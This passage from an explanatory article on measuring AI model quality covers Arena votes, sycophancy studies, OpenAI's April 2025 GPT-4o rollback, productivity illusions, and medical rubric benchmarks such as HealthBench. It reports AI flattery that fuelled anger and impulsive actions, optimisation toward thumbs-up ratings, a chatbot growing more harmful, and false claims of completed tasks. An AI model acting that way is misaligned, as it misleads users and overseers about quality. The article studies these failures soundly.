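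The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to improve the chatbots. DeepSeek's agent lengthened its chatbot's median answer from 61 tokens to 508, and the style-adjusted gap to NVIDIA's chatbot shrank from 207 points to 35. The adjustment is supposed to remove the effect of length, so the original answers were probably too short to contain what people needed. MiniMax's chatbot also gained 68 points on NVIDIA's, but its score on a test of harmful assistance, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The ratings are rough because each round had only about 800 to 1,100 usable votes, but the harmful-assistance score doesn't depend on the votes.

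Voters unsurprisingly didn't penalise this, because few would have made a harmful request, and those who did presumably wanted an answer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human preferences and likewise found that Arena votes barely rewarded less harmful answers.

Style control estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote at the same length and in the same format. Users receive the answers as they are, so the adjusted ranking shouldn't be treated as the true one. In a small extra round of direct comparisons, NVIDIA's chatbot beat the best agent-trained one by 39 votes to 18, with the rest undecided, even though their style-adjusted ratings were level. Style can also affect usefulness. A list may be easier to follow, and a step-by-step explanation is longer and more useful than a bare answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their method can't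 separate such benefits from a preference for length itself. A developer should probably look at both rankings and, where they disagree, have people read some of the answers.

### Flattery and return visits

Style control also does not adjust for the content of an answer, including whether it flatters the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed the actions of half the participants. This half rated its answers 9% higher in quality than the other half did, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

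Nobody could check who was right in those conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also used written dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. In these dilemmas, flattering answers reduced willingness to make amends by 28%, and people again rated those answers 9% higher.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that counted only return visits would probably conclude that the sycophantic chatbot was the most helpful.

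Users can also give a thumbs-up to conversations that might harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average.

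Ratings fell below the average when there were signs that the harm had actually happened, meaning that users had acted on the model's judgements or sent messages it had written for them. Some users regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These cases are rare and the classification is automated, but they are some of the only large-scale evidence of what people think after they have experienced the consequences.

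### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how these signals can fail when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others it used in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

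OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The problem had got through several kinds of testing. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

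The A/B test was a weak safeguard because of metric interference. It counted choices between answers, usage and thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings through a new reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal, and it says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed. Its account is still good evidence about the tests, since a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over concerns about the model's behaviour even when A/B results are good.

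### Feeling faster and being faster

Companies could instead ask users how much a model helped them. This is closer to what matters than asking whether they liked it, but people are poor judges of the time they save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In the study that measured time savings, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and 1,001 people did the tasks with or without one.

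| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. They apparently overlooked the time spent writing a request, which averaged 48.7 seconds, more than half of the total. Using the chatbot added 10 seconds on the easier half of the tasks.

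In another of the studies, some participants had to use the chatbot for the first two tasks, while others did those tasks themselves. Everyone could then choose whether to use it. The first group used the chatbot for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the second, although it didn't save time. Frequent use can therefore reflect habit as well as benefit.

All of these tasks took less than five minutes, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A faster model would not shorten the time people spend writing requests, but a tool built into their email might. AI may also save people effort, which timing a task does not measure, but the evidence is mixed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes a related study of 1,237 people that found no difference in speed, but those who used AI reported less effort. Someone who is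 tired at the end of the day may reasonably want that. However, in two of the studies by Yu and colleagues, people who chose to use the chatbot reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone.

Experts can also misjudge their own speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each one. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

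The slowdown finding is out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The true gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR now thinks the tools probably speed these programmers up, but considers the trial an unreliable measure of how much.

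People's refusal to work without AI is a strong sign that they value it, but it doesn't measure the benefit. The programmers in the first trial believed that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Their mistake still matters even though the tools have improved, because companies continue to estimate gains by asking their staff.

The wording of the question also changes the answer. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. The difference could be because AI leads people to do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a polished dashboard for a minor project. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and was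 confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### What users know best

Users' opinions are still necessary. A person who asks for a joke, a bedtime story or a kinder way to decline an invitation is the best judge of whether the answer suits them. They are also the best judge of its relevance, since only they know what they meant to ask.

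Votes also cover requests that no test designer would have thought of. By January 2024, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people in over 100 languages. Voters reward ability as well as length and cheerfulness. In a draft paper based on Arena votes, the economist Caoui estimates that better model intelligence accounts for 61% of the average user's gains from model improvements, and for 71% in coding. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the chatbots' progress on benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their human ratings.

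Users are less reliable judges of things they can't see, such as whether a cited fact is true or whether an agent finished a job. Arena seems to accept this, since its newer alignment ranking, which IT之家 also describes, measures whether models take actions nobody asked for or falsely claim to have completed a task.

Overriding people's preferences is much harder to justify when the issue is what is good for them. A developer who decides that users ought to want shorter answers or more criticism is substituting their own taste for the users'. Sharma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, arguing that a model which replaces the user's values with its own risks disempowering that user, even if the change is meant to help. They also accept that users may have rated some of the risky conversations more highly because they genuinely wanted to let someone else decide, which isn't always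 harmful.

A developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user had such a wish or would later regret the advice. Asking the same person again after a few weeks would give better evidence and still leave the judgement with the user. This takes longer, and people who reply may differ from those who don't. Still, the first reaction is a particularly poor substitute for the later one when the advice is about a job or a marriage.

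## Building a metric around the intended use

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge instructions could build its own metric, since none of those described so far was designed for that task. It could start by choosing a user and the decision that user will make with the draft. One metric can't easily serve both a patient deciding which tablets to take and a clinician deciding whether to sign the draft, because references to the medical record help the clinician but make the instructions harder for the patient to follow. Suppose the hospital builds a metric for the patient first.

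### From a named user to a score

The hospital then needs real cases, such as a random sample of last year's discharges with extra cases from rare but risky groups. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to get and another 27.0% used some such data. Convenient data can mislead subtly. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles awkward ones.

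Patients, pharmacists and ward doctors then say what makes instructions good or harmful. They will probably start with words like "clear" and "safe", which graders can interpret in many ways. The hospital has to turn these into criteria that someone can check by reading the page, such as "specifies whether to start, stop or continue each medicine".

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how much the detail in a rubric matters. They had models grade 490 pairs of medical answers, each pair containing one correct answer and one with a hallucination. When they removed the criteria about specific facts from a detailed rubric, the share of hard pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

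The criteria also need weights, and harmful content should lower the score. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two industry benchmarks, on pathology reports and clinical-trial documents, in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the gap between the leading models. Those models would have scored nearly the same under a rubric that only gave points for good content.

People who had no part in the design should then check the scores. If the pharmacists who wrote the criteria also check the scores, some of their agreement with the metric will come from having written it. *RubricsTree* (2026), which grades personal health assistants, compared its scores with those of six experts from outside the panel that helped design it. Its agreement with them was 0.876 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.291 for a metric already in commercial use.

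The choice of checkers also affects the result. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the judge's agreement score was 0.779 with a group of mostly junior doctors and 0.738 with a more senior group. The hospital's checkers should include patients, who can show whether they understood the page by explaining it in their own words.

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist with eight parts. The table applies it to the hospital.

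| Checklist | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | State that the score covers medicines and warning signs but not follow-up appointments, and score the two separately |
| Measure only that | Make sure correct instructions don't lose points for their layout |
| Use representative tasks | Sample from all wards and check every case |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Explain what an older dataset leaves out |
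| Prepare for contamination | Keep some cases private, so that no model can have trained on them |
| Use statistics | Give a margin of error and describe the raters |
| Analyse the errors | Read the failures and look for causes unrelated to the quality of the instructions |
| Justify the validity of the score | Explain how each criterion relates to what patients do at home |

The reviewers tried the checklist on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They consider the benchmark generally valid for its stated purpose, but it has no private questions and no error analysis. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to meet every point, and suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each omission.

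The hospital would have to repeat at least the validation whenever it changed the model or began treating a different group of patients.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, follows much of this procedure on a large scale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with each criterion worth positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 marks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

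Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. A reply earns 8 points for advising them to see a doctor today and 4 for asking the baby's age, and loses 6 for recommending aspirin. A reply that advises seeing a doctor today but also recommends aspirin, and doesn't ask the baby's age, gets (8 − 6)/12, or 17%.

HealthBench can measure whether a model asks for missing information or explains a risk in words a parent can follow, which a multiple-choice exam like MedQA can't. HealthBench can also penalise harmful advice in an otherwise good reply.

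The grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", is 0.709. A grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.44, even though physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707.

However, that check covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. The published agreement figure therefore doesn't directly show how well the grader applies most of the rubric.

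*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Benchmark designers can therefore reduce disagreement a little by writing fuller cases, although missing context and ambiguous wording account for only about 3% of it.

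HealthBench also leaves out some of the procedure. Its conversations came from language models and people trying to find weaknesses in models, so they may not reflect what patients usually ask. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the weights because physicians chose them without explaining why one point matters more than another.

More seriously, a rubric misses errors its writers didn't expect. Farrow and colleagues copied replies to 500 HealthBench questions and had a model that couldn't see the rubric insert one medical error into each copy. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the original and the altered copy most often tied on the rubric, and the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the copy did. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no noticeable difference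 to the score.

Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, though clinicians agreed that they mattered. A criterion might reward a reply for recommending the right drug but not specify the dose, and nobody can list every wrong number in advance. The original replies may also have contained errors, which would make the comparison somewhat less clear but wouldn't explain why so many scores stayed exactly the same.

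Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim in a reply against web searches. On 380 pairs with tied scores, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies. A hospital could use such a check to decide which drafts a pharmacist should read first, but it flags too many replies to be used to reject drafts automatically.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. A model has to produce the finished item, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compare it with a professional's version, without knowing which is which.

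Two good legal briefs can look quite different, so a brief can't be graded against a stored answer the way an exam question can. Comparing finished work lets the expert consider structure, judgement and presentation together, much as a client would. It is also slow, so OpenAI built an automatic grader. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). Both rates are low, so a grader at this level is better suited to comparing averages than to judging one brief.

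GDPval gives the model a complete description of the task and one attempt. Real clients often leave out what they want, change their minds and send work back. The public set also has only five tasks per occupation, 220 in total, so a law firm would learn little about its own work from it.

### AutoMetrics

Few teams can recruit 262 physicians. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a small number of user ratings, such as thumbs-up votes with no explanation. A language model reads the task description and some rated outputs, then proposes 17 LLM judges, most with a single criterion or a rubric. The method adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics and picks the 30 that seem most relevant.

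It then scores the rated outputs with all 30 and gives each metric a weight. The method, partial least squares, chooses the weights w that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

where X contains the standardised metric scores, y contains the users' ratings, and the weights have a fixed total length. With one component, each metric's weight is simply proportional to its correlation with the ratings. This is a crude rule, but it is safer than ordinary regression when there are 30 metrics and only 80 ratings. The program keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, refits them and writes a report. It also drops any newly written judge whose weight is negative.

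The table shows Kendall's tau with human ratings on outputs that the researchers had not used for fitting. Qwen3-32B was the judge model.

| What people rated | Best existing metric | Ordinary LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code edits, accepted or rejected | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
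| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

The fitted metric comes first on all five tasks, but the gains vary. On chatbot helpfulness, for which good metrics already existed, fitting hardly helped. On product descriptions, where no existing metric was made for the task, tau rose by 40% over the ordinary judge. (The paper gives its largest gain as 33.4%, which doesn't match its own table.)

Even the best of these correlations is modest. Ignoring ties, a metric with a tau of 0.382 orders 69% of pairs correctly, and one with a tau of 0.145 orders 57%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, the metric for travel plans had a tau of −0.034, worse than the ordinary judge's 0.199. That task had only 37 rated examples for fitting, whereas performance in the three larger datasets levelled off at about 80.

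Ryan and colleagues also used the method to improve an airline customer-service agent. The agent's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72% when they tuned it with the fitted metric, and to 68% when they tuned it with the benchmark's own check of the records. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error. The fitted metric's result is encouraging, but the ratings used to fit it came from that same check, not from customers.

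A metric fitted to users' ratings also misses whatever those users overlook. If they give a thumbs-up to confident errors, the program will give weight to criteria that reward confidence. Someone who knows the subject needs to read the five criteria and remove any that are there by accident.

### Two clinical comparisons with opposite results

A metric made for a particular field doesn't always change the decision. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of three general-purpose models with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises the study's three tests: 500 MedQA exam questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 questions that doctors had asked a general-purpose model at work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions without knowing which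 system had written them.

The general models beat the clinical products on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores. On MedQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 got 88.0% and the lowest-scoring general model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 77.0%, while OpenEvidence got 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. On the doctors' own questions, the clinical products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

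A hospital choosing between the two kinds of product would therefore have made the same decision with a cheap multiple-choice exam as with the expensive clinical review. The hospital couldn't have known this in advance, but the result is a good reason to run the generic test first and ask whether one built for the hospital's intended use is likely to change the choice.

AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and serious methodological errors. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* discusses one of OpenEvidence's objections, that general models had already seen common benchmark questions. Having seen the questions could have raised the models' MedQA scores, but it is a poor explanation for the clinicians' ratings, because the doctors' questions were not public.

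Another study from the same month reached the opposite conclusion. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with the same Gemini model and newer versions of two of the general models.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from doctors | 100, sent to a general-purpose model | 620, sent to OpenEvidence |
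| Raters | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians in the question's specialty |
| Method | Rate each answer separately | Choose between two answers |
| Preferred | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues scored each system by subtracting the share of comparisons it lost from the share it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. GPT-5.5's answers were the shorter of the two in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better when its answer was longer. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

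In each study, doctors had originally put the questions to one kind of product, and that kind won. People probably ask each tool the questions it handles well, so either set of questions could favour its source. That doesn't fully explain the results, because Feng and colleagues also tested the systems on HealthBench questions, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the general models led on HealthBench by at least 14 points. The two studies used different product versions and selections of questions, but the scoring method may well have contributed to the reversal.

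OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues. That is a reason for caution, though the researchers don't work for the company and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted finished the survey, and about half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin. Agreement among the physicians was fairly low, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

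LLM judges would have been a poor replacement for the physicians. The judges mostly picked the same winner, but the rankings from a panel of three had almost no correlation, on average, with the physicians' rankings (mean tau of −0.067).

Neither study settles the question for a particular hospital. A hospital would do better to have its own clinicians compare answers to their own questions. Neither study measured patient outcomes, and Spichak, in a news article for the medical publisher JMIR, describes a general lack of independent evidence on whether these products improve patients' health.

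### Checking a metric with a human sample

A hospital that has built a metric will want to run it on thousands of drafts, far more than people can read. It can still correct the result by having people rate a small random sample. The calculation is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = metric's average on the large set − metric's average error on the rated sample

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 outputs. Users and the judge then both rate another 300, drawn at random from the same source.

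| | Users pass | Users fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 180 | 63 | 243 (81%) |
| Judge fails | 9 | 48 | 57 (19%) |
| Total | 189 (63%) | 111 (37%) | 300 |

On these 300, the judge's pass rate is 18 points too high, so the estimate is 82 − 18, or 64%.

To find the margin of error, count each false pass as +1, each false failure as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. The variance of these errors is 72/300 − 0.18², or 0.208, and the standard error of the estimate is

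√(0.208/300 + 0.82 × 0.18/10,000) = 2.7 percentage points

The users' 300 ratings alone give an estimate of 63% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts improves the precision only about as much as collecting 30 more user ratings would.

The hospital can get more from the same data by trusting the judge less. An equivalent way to write the estimate is

estimate = users' average + w × (metric's average on the large set − metric's average on the rated sample)

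With w = 1, this is 63 + (82 − 81), or 64% again. The error is smallest when w is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 63.6% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The same precision would take about 383 ratings from users alone, so the judge now reduces the number of user ratings needed by 22%. That is useful if the raters are doctors, but it is a far smaller reduction than you might expect from the judge's 76% agreement with users.

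When the large set is much bigger than the sample, the share of ratings saved is approximately the square of the metric's correlation with human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%, and 0.8 saves about 64%. A constant bias doesn't matter. A judge that added exactly 18 points to every score would save nearly all the ratings, because a few would be enough to estimate the bias and subtract it. Even a metric that reliably gives bad outputs higher scores is useful if it is given a negative weight.

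*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) ranks metrics by how many human ratings they would save when comparing two translation systems on the same texts. For each pair of systems, it correlates the differences between their human scores on each text with the differences between their metric scores, then squares the correlation. A metric's value is the average of these squares over all pairs. A metric with a value of 0.4 would save about 40% of the human ratings.

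They tested the method on six WMT datasets, with 25 to 35 metrics each. MetricX saved considerably more human ratings than BLEU, but BLEU still saved some. Ranking the metrics by ratings saved gave an order that differed substantially from the usual system-level rankings and was closer to segment-level ones. The metric that ranks systems best may therefore not be the best one to combine with human ratings.

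The experiments also show the danger of using a metric alone. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge for translation. The intervals were very narrow because the judge had scored many texts, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. After correction with human ratings, close to 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

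The method can fail if the rated sample is very small, because the usual significance test then produces too many false positives. Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test in that case. They also found it more efficient to have people rate both systems on the same texts. Using different texts for each system raised the variance by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. All of their data comes from translation, so the increase could be larger or smaller for other tasks.

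The sample also has to be random. Users who choose to click a thumbs-up button may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so the formula would correct the metric towards their opinions instead of everyone's. The hospital should pick drafts at random and follow up until it has ratings for nearly all of them. It also needs new ratings after each major change to the model, since the judge's scores may be more lenient for the new model's style.

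### What a fitted metric costs

Experts' time is the most obvious expense. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of only about two minutes per comparison, but finding them took 12,000 emails. The researchers describe the cost of collecting such ratings again as a barrier to keeping benchmarks current. A metric built from 80 ordinary user ratings costs much less but is rougher.

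A metric built for one use also covers less. Adapting HealthBench for Japan meant checking the automatic graders against physicians again, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) did with 997 graded items from 77 cases. Its two physicians agreed on about three quarters of the items they both graded. Doctors' questions also differ from patients', so OpenAI made a separate version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as having 525 cases and a score adjusted for answer length. The benchmark averages only about two criteria per question, and it did hardly better than chance in the experiment with inserted errors.

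*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a broader collection, MedHELM, which covers 121 medical tasks from a list that clinicians checked. A hospital could look up the few tasks that resemble its own, but it would still be relying on other hospitals' cases.

All benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best model beat the expert score on MedQA by 7.7 percentage points, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. Fitted metrics can also become less reliable for other reasons. A new drug guideline can immediately make a criterion wrong. Ryan and colleagues found that their metrics did worse when a different language model ran them, so a developer who upgrades the judge model should fit the metric again.

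After each such change, new scores can't be compared with old ones. If the hospital's score rises from 70% to 78% in the month it rewrites the rubric, nobody can tell whether the drafts got better. The hospital can avoid this by saving a few hundred old drafts and scoring them with both versions of the rubric. Comparing itself with other hospitals is harder, because each would have its own criteria. A generic benchmark is still useful for that, and for narrowing twenty models to three before the doctors and patients start reading drafts.
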